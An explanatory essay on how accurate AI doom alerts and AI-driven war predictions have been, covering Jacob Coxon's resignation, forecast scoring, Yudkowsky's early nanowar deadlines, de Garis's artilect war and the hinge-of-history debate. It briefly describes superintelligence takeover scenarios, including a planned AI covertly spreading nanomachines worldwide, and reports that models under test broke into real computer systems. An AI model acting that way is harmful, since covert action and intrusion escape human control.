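# Singularity alerts and war predictions in the AI debate: how urgent claims spread and how accurate they have been

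## What is a singularity alert, and what would make one accurate?

A singularity alert is a public claim that a drastic event involving artificial intelligence (AI) is near and that people must act now. Writers and researchers have issued such alerts since the 1960s. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI company, in a series of posts on the social network X. He had worked on training AI models there and, before that, at OpenAI, another leading AI company. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had already drawn over 115 million views when Axios quoted that sentence in *Scoop* (2026).

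Most alerts combine some or all of four parts: an event, a deadline, a claim that the present is decisive, and a demand for action. Coxon's has all four. The event is human extinction, and the deadline is the end of the decade. Coxon told WIRED that colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Coxon also urged researchers at the labs to "call for different conditions" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*), and a later post in the thread raised the possibility of a "temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

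A reader can accept one part of an alert and reject another. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepted Coxon's account of what staff at the labs think but rejected extinction by 2030, arguing that nobody has convincingly explained how a superintelligent machine would get from wanting people gone to killing everyone. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticized Coxon's demand instead, saying that he named no project to shut down and proposed no law. That criticism is a little unfair, because besides the ban, Coxon suggested to WIRED that OpenAI and Anthropic start by agreeing on limits to AI that improves itself. Gonzales adds, however, that there is no broad consensus on where such limits should lie.

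Coxon's most quoted sentence, read literally, is a claim about beliefs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), confirmed it the next day and put his own odds of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the figure as a personal estimate, and paddo calls it a belief and not a measurement. Hubinger's reply is good evidence of what some people at Anthropic think. Its value as evidence about extinction depends on the reasoning behind the estimate, which his short post does not give.

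### The basic terms

The singularity is the point at which machines smarter than humans make the future unpredictable, or transform it very fast. Many writers expect it to come through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research, build better systems that do the research faster, and soon far exceed human ability. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that Coxon gave it as his reason for leaving Anthropic. The loop does not guarantee an explosion, because if each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI that helps build its successor may only keep progress at its old pace.

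Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work, and superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it, but definitions vary. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, counts a system as AGI only if it is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of a bill in the US Congress, requires less than that even for superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill could therefore ban a system as superintelligence that the AI Futures Project would not count as AGI. Because of such differences, two people who both predict superintelligence by 2030 may mean events that are years apart.

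### The forms alerts take

A dated forecast gives an event and a year, often with a probability, and need not include a call to action. For example, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought an "Automated Coder" was as likely as not to arrive by mid-2028. The group defines this as an AI so useful that a leading lab would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

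Kokotajlo also led the writing of the best-known scenario, *AI 2027*, a story of the coming years that he and his co-authors published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that vague statements are more likely to come true, but that working through specific hypotheses is valuable even when a particular one is unlikely. If a story has ten steps, each 90% likely given the steps before it, the whole story has only about a 35% chance of coming true. It therefore makes more sense to grade a scenario piece by piece than as a whole.

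Open letters put the demand first. The signers of a 2023 letter called on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a guide to another US bill, quotes that letter next to a later call to prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. Anyone could check whether the labs paused, but the 2023 letter included no date by which harm would follow if they did not.

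People take a warning more seriously when the speaker gives something up by resigning. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested, although he still held equity in OpenAI. That is a reason to think him sincere, but it has little bearing on whether he is right. Some earlier resignations came with warnings that contained even less to check. When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, he warned that "the world is in peril", according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That phrase doesn't specify an event or a date.

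Countdown clocks are even harder to check. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by researchers from the atomic bomb project, has kept its Doomsday Clock since 1947, but the clock's setting in seconds to midnight doesn't correspond to a date or a probability. War warnings are easier to check because everyone would notice an armed conflict between states competing over AI, or between people and machines. Some extinction alerts are effectively war warnings. Marcus complains that the people who issue them imagine a war between humans and machines but know almost nothing about how war works.

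### Scoring a probability

Coxon used the word "could" without giving a probability, so his sentence is compatible with a 1% chance of extinction and with a 60% chance. If the decade ends without extinction, he will not have been wrong. Testing a forecaster requires probabilities, preferably many of them.

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply: of all the things they call 70% likely, about 70% occur. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to check weather forecasts, gives each forecast a mark. Write p for the stated probability, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Then

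score = (p − o)²

and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Ten such forecasts with seven hits average (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The squaring penalizes exaggeration heavily. If the same forecaster had said 90% each time, the same seven hits would give (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, no better than answering 50% throughout, and saying 100% each time would give 0.30. Understatement also worsens the score, with 60% each time giving 0.22. Calibration is only part of skill. A forecaster who said 100% for the seven events that happened and 0% for the three that did not would also be calibrated, but would score 0, the best possible score.

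Nobody can score a prediction without resolution criteria, the stated test for judging it true or false. "The end of the decade" could mean the last day of 2029 or of 2030. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) assumed 2030. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, but their agreement on the danger does not mean they agree on the forecast, because Hubinger's own ten-year window runs to September 2036. If the risk were the same in every year, a 10% chance over those ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030.

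A clear test can also measure the wrong thing. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* in mid-2026, the worst miss was on how much the public cares about AI, because the survey the group had chosen to measure this showed no rise. The group wondered whether another measure would have been better, since AI did seem more prominent than a year before. That may be so, but forecasters who choose a new measure after seeing the result can excuse almost any error. The Automated Coder milestone has a different weakness. Its definition is exact, but it depends on what a company would do if it had to choose between its engineers and its AI, and no company has to make that choice.

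### The likeliest year and the median year

An honest forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over many years, but a headline gives only one. The modal year is the one the forecaster thinks most likely. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The two often differ for AI milestones because the spread is lopsided: the event cannot come before today, but it can come very late or never. Members of the AI Futures Project also expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow in later years, which would stretch the late possibilities over a longer period.

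Suppose that someone in early 2025 held the following invented odds for the arrival of AGI.

| Year of arrival | Chance | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |
| 2026 | 8% | 10% |
| 2027 | 14% | 24% |
| 2028 | 11% | 35% |
| 2029 | 8% | 43% |
| 2030 | 6% | 49% |
| 2031 | 5% | 54% |
| 2032–2035 | 14% | 68% |
| 2036–2045 | 17% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

This person's modal year for AGI is 2027, and their median is 2031. They can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is a 76% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of that year.

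*AI 2027* was in much the same position. In April 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is roughly a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median had moved to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. The Guardian, The Washington Post and other newspapers compared the old modal year with the new medians, which made the change look bigger than it was. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not displayed its old medians very prominently.

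### Forecasts and conditional warnings

Many alerts state or imply the condition "unless we act", which affects how they can be tested. Suppose a speaker thinks catastrophe is 40% likely if governments do nothing and 5% likely if they step in, and thinks the two courses are equally probable. The speaker's warning is 40%, but the speaker's overall forecast is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%. If governments step in and no catastrophe follows, the outcome is evidence about the 5% and the 22.5%, but it doesn't test the 40%, which applied only if governments did nothing. An effective warning can therefore leave the same record as a baseless one. To tell them apart, one has to look at places where nobody acted, or at the intermediate steps that the speaker said would come first.

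It also helps if the speaker says beforehand what would count as acting. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their evaluations in the summer of 2026 after models under test broke into real computer systems. These pauses fall well short of the ban that Coxon raised, but if 2030 passes without disaster, people will be able to argue over whether the pauses deserve credit or were trivial. A warning that specifies a measure and its duration leaves less room for that dispute.

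Forecasts can also be conditional. The AI Futures Project announced in mid-2026 that its dates now assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its earlier materials had implied some allowance for slowdowns, though some of the forecasters were assuming none. A late arrival would now count against the group only if it happened without heavy regulation.

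### Why one rare-event claim cannot be scored alone

Extinction claims are also hard to score, even when they give a clear deadline and a probability. If people are still alive in September 2036, a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction by then would get a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better. A 1% forecast would score 0.0001, and a flat denial would score zero. The denial gets the best score whenever anyone survives to do the scoring. The gaps are tiny because a decade without extinction is nearly as likely on the 10% view as on the 1% view.

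Forecasts of ordinary rare events can be tested by pooling them. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of fifty unrelated events, about five should happen, and the chance that none does is about 0.5%. If the true chance of each were 1%, the chance that none happens would be about 60%. Fifty misses would therefore be strong evidence that 10% was too high. The events must be separate, though, so fifty people repeating the same warning about the same extinction count as only one test.

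Extinction predictions cannot fill such a pool, but the same people can be scored on nearer claims, such as what AI will be able to do next year or when it will reach a given milestone. A good record on those claims is a stronger reason to take someone's view of AI progress seriously than to accept their estimate of extinction risk, which also depends on how governments, armies and ordinary people would respond. Marcus sees little reason to think that staff at AI labs have broad expertise in how the world works outside their technical field.

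## How did early singularity writers tie their deadlines to predicted wars?

According to *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), the British mathematician I. J. Good described the intelligence explosion as early as 1959. His best-known statement of it, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), begins with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. He thought someone would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

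Good's sentence leaves open what people needed saving from. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat points to the nuclear arms race and to Good's work on the code-breaking computers that helped Britain defeat Germany in the Second World War. After that work, Good could easily have imagined a machine coming to the rescue again. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from a friend of Good's, Good recalled writing the sentence during the Cold War and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from stopping the machines. If Barrat is right about 1965, Good first saw conflict between states as a reason to build the machine early, and later as the reason nobody could stop it.

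The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made "singularity" the usual name for the event. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He gave exact years because another writer had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Boys Who Cried AI's *Vernor Vinge*, an entry in an online archive of failed predictions, marks the forecast as wrong because Vinge's abstract promised the means to create such intelligence "within thirty years", a period that ended in 2023, although the range in the essay doesn't end until 2030.

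Vinge didn't predict a particular war, but he argued in his essay that rivalry would make a ban on superhuman AI fail. In his view, the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a country that outlawed such AI would only ensure that someone else got it first.

### *The Plan to Singularity*

Eliezer Yudkowsky based his deadline for smarter-than-human AI on a predicted war. In *SITE*, a message to a mailing list on New Year's Day, Yudkowsky (2000) announced a plan to build such AI, with a target date of 2010 if work began soon. He was 20 and wanted it as fast as possible, though he later became one of the most prominent people warning that it would kill everyone. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) explained that 2010 was "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play", not the most likely date for success, and that 2005 would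 be better.

To find the deadline, Yudkowsky estimated when each of several technologies would arrive if the world carried on at its current pace and none of the others came first. Of these, he feared nanotechnology, meaning machines that could build things atom by atom. Eric Drexler, the engineer who had popularized the idea, had suggested 2015. Yudkowsky estimated a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with even odds by 2012, then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of recent breakthroughs and investments. He put AI at 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) at 2040. He called the figures best guesses and admitted that he was leaving out where most of them came from.

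If those dates were right, the world would have nanotechnology for about ten years before it had superhuman AI, and Yudkowsky doubted that it would survive that decade. He expected powerful organizations to rush to develop nanotech weapons, try to keep them from everyone else, and use them immediately for blackmail or attack. Individuals would try to steal the weapons or seize power. He thought the result would be nuclear war, war with nanotech weapons ("nanowar"), or possibly something worse. Most people would probably be casualties, and there was a significant chance that nobody would survive. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits, which help explain why the Cold War never became a nuclear war, and that nanotech weapons lack those limits.

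He admitted that he had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, and that he struggled to imagine how governments, or even he himself, would react. This is a serious gap, because whether a new weapon leads to war depends on those reactions.

Yudkowsky saw AI as the way out because he thought it was comparatively easy to speed up, while uploading was too far off to arrive in time. His group would first create a new programming language, called Flare, and a set of open-source AI tools that made programming cheaper. Companies would adopt the tools, and the AI industry that grew around them would contribute to a "seed AI" able to redesign itself. He allowed about four years to gain a substantial number of users and six for everything else, which gives a date of 2010. He conceded that this made the date on his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt a little unrealistic.

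To prevent nanowar, the finished AI would then develop nanotechnology before anyone else, probably within days, and quietly spread tiny machines around the world until there were enough to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. Yudkowsky relied on secrecy and the AI's own guidance to keep anyone from interfering. A government that discovered such a project in time would have had a strong reason to attack it.

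The plan's 30% probability of nanowar is an illustration of how to choose between actions, not a forecast. Yudkowsky supposed that one action has a 30% chance of leading to nanowar and a 50% chance of leading to the Singularity, while another has a 20% chance of nanowar and a 45% chance of the Singularity. The second action is better if avoiding nanowar matters more than half as much as reaching the Singularity. He said he had never actually used this arithmetic. He gave no real probability for nanowar, but he expected nanotech weapons to destroy the world if nobody intervened.

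### Planning for a third world war

Yudkowsky also planned for nanotechnology arriving before AI. The priority would then be for some part of humanity to survive, most likely in space stations. His group could also design a cruder AI in advance, to run on the far more powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible.

Under the heading "After WWIII", he wrote that the mere prospect of nanotechnology might set off a general nuclear war. He thought such a war probably wouldn't kill everyone, and that Australia might have a good chance of surviving. In his view, the war would only postpone the deadline, because civilization would lose ten or fifty years and then face the same race between AI and nanotechnology. He therefore suggested an "Australian Backup Initiative" to store knowledge of AI and computing where it would survive the war, so that AI would have better odds the second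 time.

Most alerts are meant for as many people as possible, but Yudkowsky wanted to reach programmers, writers and rich donors in Silicon Valley, and hoped that politicians and television would take no interest. Public alarm threatened the deadline because it could lead to laws that slowed AI down. He reckoned that it took at least 1,000 readers to produce one useful supporter. He wanted introductory articles to leave out the most shocking ideas, partly because journalists quote striking passages out of context, and to send curious readers to websites that contained more. But readers who went on to the rest should never feel that they had been lied to. He doubted that the subject would stay within a small circle for long, and thought that if his side didn't spread the idea, someone else would.

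### What happened to the dates

Yudkowsky and two supporters, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 to pursue the goal. In 2001, the institute published an estimate for its own AI, shown in the last row of this table.

| Event | Yudkowsky's date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology that builds things atom by atom | Even odds by 2010–2012; 95% between 2002 and 2020 | Nobody has built it |
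| Nuclear or nanotech war | Soon after nanotechnology | No such war, and no nanotechnology to cause one |
| Superhuman AI at the pace of 2000 | 2020 | Did not arrive by 2020 |
| Target for building AI first | 2005–2010 | Missed |
| The Singularity Institute's own superhuman AI | 2005–2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | The institute never built one |

The nanotechnology forecast was the least accurate. Yudkowsky gave at least a 95% chance of arrival by 2020, which earns a Brier score of at least 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. He also expected nanotechnology to come before AI, but AI has advanced enormously since 2010 while Drexler's machines remain hypothetical. The dangerous decade he expected between the two never began, so his 2010 deadline had no basis. His claim that nanotechnology would cause a war remains untested because the technology has not arrived.

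The plan's 2010 date was a target, so it would be unfair to score it as a prediction. Little more than a year later, in 2001, the institute did make a prediction, giving 2008 or 2010 as its best guess for when its AI would surpass humans. By then Yudkowsky had added a note to the plan saying that a better understanding of AI design might let a small private team succeed with fewer resources. He had technical reasons for moving from a target to a prediction, but it is suspicious that the new estimate matched the old deadline.

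### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) uses these early forecasts to argue against giving Yudkowsky's opinion on AI risk special weight. Garfinkel's two clearest examples are a 1999 essay, in which Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would come "no later than 2010" and threaten extinction, and the institute's 2001 estimate. He thought the nanotechnology forecast was especially relevant because it resembled Yudkowsky's view by 2022, when Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing everyone at close to 100%. In both 1999 and 2022, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that an emerging technology would soon bring doom. Garfinkel also knew of no place where Yudkowsky had publicly taken such misses into account.

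Garfinkel acknowledged that he had picked the examples because they were bad, and that a full review would surely give a better impression. He put the chance that he would later want to correct something in the post at about 50%. His examples show that Yudkowsky made at least two confident forecasts that failed badly, but measuring how often he was wrong would require a list of his predictions that nobody had chosen by their outcome.

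Yudkowsky's defenders first objected that the material was old. One compared citing it to criticizing somebody for a high-school essay, and pointed out that the institute had called its 2001 estimate "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding. Garfinkel had already granted that it might be unfair to bring up something Yudkowsky wrote at about 20, but he thought you can tell a good deal about how people will think later from how they think at that age.

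Defenders also pointed out that Yudkowsky had disowned the early writing. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Someone replied that disowning an opinion doesn't remove a bad prediction from the record. That is right, but a forecaster who understands a mistake is less likely to repeat it, so it matters what Yudkowsky thought the mistake was.

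In a later dialogue, Yudkowsky describes a teenaged futurist, plainly himself, who in 1999 predicted AI in 2020 and nanowar before 2015. He defends the futurist by saying that almost nobody at the time attached probability distributions to forecasts. This defense doesn't fit *The Plan to Singularity*, which he published within about a year of that forecast. In it, he gave a distribution for nanotechnology and wrote that people should express beliefs as curves and probabilities. He had the right method in 2000, but his distribution was much too narrow.

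### De Garis's artilect war

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who was trying to build an artificial brain at Xiamen University in China, expected the war to be about AI itself. In *The Artilect War*, a short paper on the theme of his 2005 book, he predicted that a dispute over whether to build "artilects" (godlike artificial intellects) would dominate world politics this century and end in a war that kills billions.

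He expected three parties to form. Cosmists would want to build artilects and would regard it almost as a religious duty. Terrans would oppose the Cosmists because artilects might come to see humans as pests and wipe them out. Cyborgs would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, which Terrans would consider nearly as bad.

In de Garis's scenario, humans would lose any fight against artilects once they exist, so Terrans who want to stop them by force have to strike while they can still win. He thought the Terrans would accept killing millions of Cosmists to save billions of people. The Cosmists foresee this and arm themselves in advance. He imagined the conflict building over decades. As household robots get smarter every year, the public begins to worry and political parties form around the issue. Assassinations of company heads and sabotage of robot factories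 follow. Finally, the Terrans seize control of a world government and begin a purge, and the Cosmists hit back.

De Garis, like Yudkowsky, ties the deadline to a war. Yudkowsky expected a war and thought his side had to finish the AI before it started, while de Garis's Terrans expect the AI and think they have to start a war before anyone finishes it. People who accept either argument will think it too risky to wait for better evidence, and rivals who see them hurrying have a reason to hurry too.

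De Garis arrived at billions of deaths by extending a graph of the numbers killed in major wars: 1 million in the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50–100 million in the Second. An exponential curve through the first and last of these reaches about five billion by the 2070s. But the graph omits the Taiping Rebellion in China (1850–1864), which by common estimates killed at least 20 million people. If the curve starts there instead, it gives roughly 600 million deaths for a war in 2080. Such a graph also shows only how deadly a major war might be, not whether one will happen.

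The case for a war at all is weaker. De Garis used to ask his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, and they usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. He took this as a sign of how bitter the conflict would be, but he also noticed that most people, himself included, felt torn, and people who feel torn are unlikely to fight a war of extermination. His political predictions are also hard to reconcile. He expected the American and Chinese defense ministries to favor building artilects because neither could let the other get ahead, but he also expected a world government by the middle of the century, which would remove much of that rivalry.

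The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, who debated the question with de Garis in a BBC program, was optimistic about what such machines would mean for humanity. Other critics called the war scenario silly. They argued that opponents of technology have never had much power and are seldom warlike, and they expected protest movements and demands to tax the people who got rich from technology. Some accused de Garis of predicting the end of the world to attract money for his own machines, which doesn't address his argument. The critics' prediction of protest has been more accurate so far, since American opponents of superintelligence have turned to open letters and bills in Congress. But de Garis also expected political parties to argue before any violence, so peaceful politics in the 2020s is only weak evidence against him.

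De Garis placed the war in the second half of the century, usually late in it, so nobody can check this prediction for decades. He told the Discovery Channel in 2000 that he, at least, would die peacefully in his bed, but that he feared for his grandchildren. One of the technical forecasts behind his scenario was that computers would store one bit on a single atom by about 2020, allowing a handheld device to hold a trillion trillion bits. IBM researchers stored a bit on a single atom in 2017, but only in a laboratory, and the largest drives on sale today hold less than a hundred-millionth of what he predicted. The hardware still has half a century to reach that capacity before the predicted war.

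## Why do alerts describe the present as the decisive moment?

Yudkowsky and de Garis both justified their urgency by predicting a war, but many people who predict no particular war also believe they live in the most important period of human history. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave this belief its usual name. "We live during the hinge of history," he wrote in 2011. He thought people would soon have the power to transform themselves and their successors, and that if they acted wisely for a few centuries, their descendants could spread through the galaxy. He had made a similar claim in 1984, but the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill points out in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) that Parfit hardly argued for it.

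Others supplied the arguments, which MacAskill sorts into two views. The first is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", the astronomer Carl Sagan's phrase for the period when a civilization can destroy itself but has not yet learned to control its inventions. The philosopher Toby Ord develops this idea in *The Precipice* (2020). He dates the period from the first nuclear test in 1945 and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) in the next hundred years at one in six. He attributes almost two-thirds of that risk to AI.

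On the second view, the present matters because somebody may soon be able to determine the future permanently. Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI risk to a wide audience, thinks the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Its goals would then determine what happens to all the resources humanity could ever have reached. He calls this quite possibly the most important challenge people have faced and, "whether we succeed or fail", probably the last one they will face.

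Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *The Most Important Century*, a series of blog posts from 2021, that the 21st century could be the most important in human history. He reasoned that AI able to do scientific research could lead quickly to a galaxy-wide civilization whose character might then stay fixed for billions of years. He put the chance of such AI at more than 10% by 2036 and about two-thirds by 2100. To people who found this too wild, he replied that every view of humanity's long-run future is wild, including the view that people will never leave Earth.

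### How small probabilities become urgent

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad retells Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second war would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives that might have followed.

Expected value puts this thought into numbers by multiplying the size of an outcome by its probability. Suppose a measure cuts the risk of extinction by one in a million. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the measure saves 8,000 lives in expectation. Bostrom estimated that extinction would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives, even if humans never settled space. By that estimate, the same measure is worth ten billion lives. Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* quotes Bostrom's own example, in which a cut a hundred times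 smaller is still worth a hundred million lives.

People who accept this reasoning can't dismiss an alert as improbable, because even a tiny probability is enough to make it matter. But the same reasoning applies to harm. A badly designed law that raised the risk by one in a million would mean an expected loss of ten billion lives, and nobody can measure changes that small. For example, if one country paused its AI research, the pause might reduce the danger from haste but increase the danger that a less careful rival develops advanced AI first. We could then only guess whether the pause would do more good than harm. MacAskill conceded in 2020 that philosophers had no good theory of how to evaluate tiny probabilities of enormous value.

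High stakes also don't determine when to act. MacAskill calculated that people who care about the distant future could invest their money at 5% a year and, after 200 years, leave their successors 17,000 times as much to spend. Spending it now makes sense only if the present offers unusually good opportunities, so he wanted to know whether this really is the hinge of history.

### The argument from priors

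MacAskill began with the prior, the probability a claim deserves before anyone looks at the specific evidence for it. Suppose that civilization lasts for 1,000 centuries and that one of them is the most important. The prior probability that it is ours is 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 50% would take evidence about 1,000 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A ratio of 100 to 1, which statisticians often call decisive, would raise it only to about 9%.

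On MacAskill's own figures, the claim needs much stronger evidence. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential people is 1 in 100 million. Raising that to 10% would take evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. He estimated that for a randomized trial with a just-significant result, this ratio is about three to one. In 2020 he saw no reason to give informal arguments about future technology much more weight than that.

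MacAskill thought that people who conclude they are living at the hinge of history should suspect their own reasoning. Every order of a shuffled deck is extremely unlikely, but if the cards come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. People's judgment of their own time may be skewed because its events are more vivid to them than those of other periods, and people who want more done about extinction may also be biased toward thinking the risk is high.

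One of his examples is Li Si, who more than 2,000 years ago urged the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin to conquer its rivals, telling him, "This is the one moment in 10,000 ages." The example is awkward because Li Si was right that the moment mattered, though he surely exaggerated how unusual it was. Qin unified China within a generation, and emperors ruled there, with interruptions, until 1912.

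Ord rejected the prior itself. If extinction or a permanent lock-in of somebody's values happens early, it can't happen again later, so distant centuries should get less of the probability than near ones. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries without such an event. If nobody knows the chance per century, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula, puts it at 1 in 2,002 for the next one. Ord would rather measure history in human lives than in years. About one in twenty of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the figure to around 5%, or half that on the version of the formula he prefers.

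MacAskill objected that the result depends heavily on which group of people one counts, and that the method would imply that the most influential people very probably lived in the past. The two philosophers are partly answering different questions. MacAskill asks who can do the most good with a given sum of money, while Ord asks whether something irreversible is about to happen. Most alerts are about Ord's question, so his prior is more relevant. Starting from 5%, evidence that is 19 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would raise the probability to 50%.

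In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis* (2022), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen objected that the claim MacAskill was testing assumed a vast future. For Parfit, the hinge is a time when survival is in doubt. If there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last, the chance of being among the million most influential people from now on is at least 1 in 77,000. MacAskill's calculation, for a future in which humanity settles the stars, gave 1 in a million trillion. Mogensen is right that a low prior can't rule out a near-term catastrophe, but he assumes a 10% risk of extinction, which a person issuing an alert has to establish.

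MacAskill has since changed his mind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives career advice, he said he had been informally comparing predictions that assume broad trends will continue with predictions based on the details of a particular technology. He thought the second kind had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI. He wished he had kept a formal score, and acknowledged that superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, do not share many of his new views. An informal tally is weak evidence, because successes are easier to remember than failures. His better reason is that by 2025 there were measured trends in computing power and tests of how well AI can do AI research, which answers much of his old complaint that the case lacked data.

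### The time-of-perils objection

Thorstad grants that the risk is high and argues that this makes preventing extinction less valuable than people suppose. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

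Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, leaving later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving the century goes up by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus the expected value of everything after it. The gain is therefore f × v, which doesn't depend on r. A higher risk means there is more risk to remove, but also a shorter expected future, and the two effects cancel. Cutting the risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk was 20% or 0.2%.

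Reducing a high risk has astronomical value only if the danger soon falls and then stays low. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of human life, for cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20% per century throughout the dangerous period.

| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
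| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on staying alive. If it lasts all year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might as well enjoy the time that is left.

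Thorstad sees little reason to expect the period of danger to be short, because new technology created the risk and later technology will probably be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds their accounts of how this would happen too thin. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies would spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more. Thorstad replies that this assumes governments spend the right amount, although each country would rather let others pay.

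One answer is that people could spread to other planets, which Rendall (2024) discusses in *Space settlement and the time of perils*. That would help against asteroids, but MacAskill doubts that it would help much against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow people to a second planet. *Extinction risk and longtermism* gives a better answer for AI. If people survive the creation of superintelligence, they don't face that risk again every century. A benign superintelligence might also remove the other dangers. Thorstad mentions a version of this argument in a footnote but leaves it aside because it raises too many questions about AI for one paper. His objection is therefore weakest against the people who issue AI alerts. But they have to defend two large claims, that superintelligence might kill everyone and that a benign one would keep people safe for a very long time.

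Other defenders reply that even a small chance of lasting safety is enough. A 1% chance of the best case in the table is worth 1.6 centuries, sixteen times the value in Thorstad's simplest model. That is correct, but the argument then depends on the basis for the 1% estimate.

The argument also affects how people spend money on other problems. Longtermists, who regard improving the distant future as a key moral priority, often call AI the leading existential risk of this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about AI risk therefore weaken the broader case for longtermism and make work on poverty or global health relatively more attractive.

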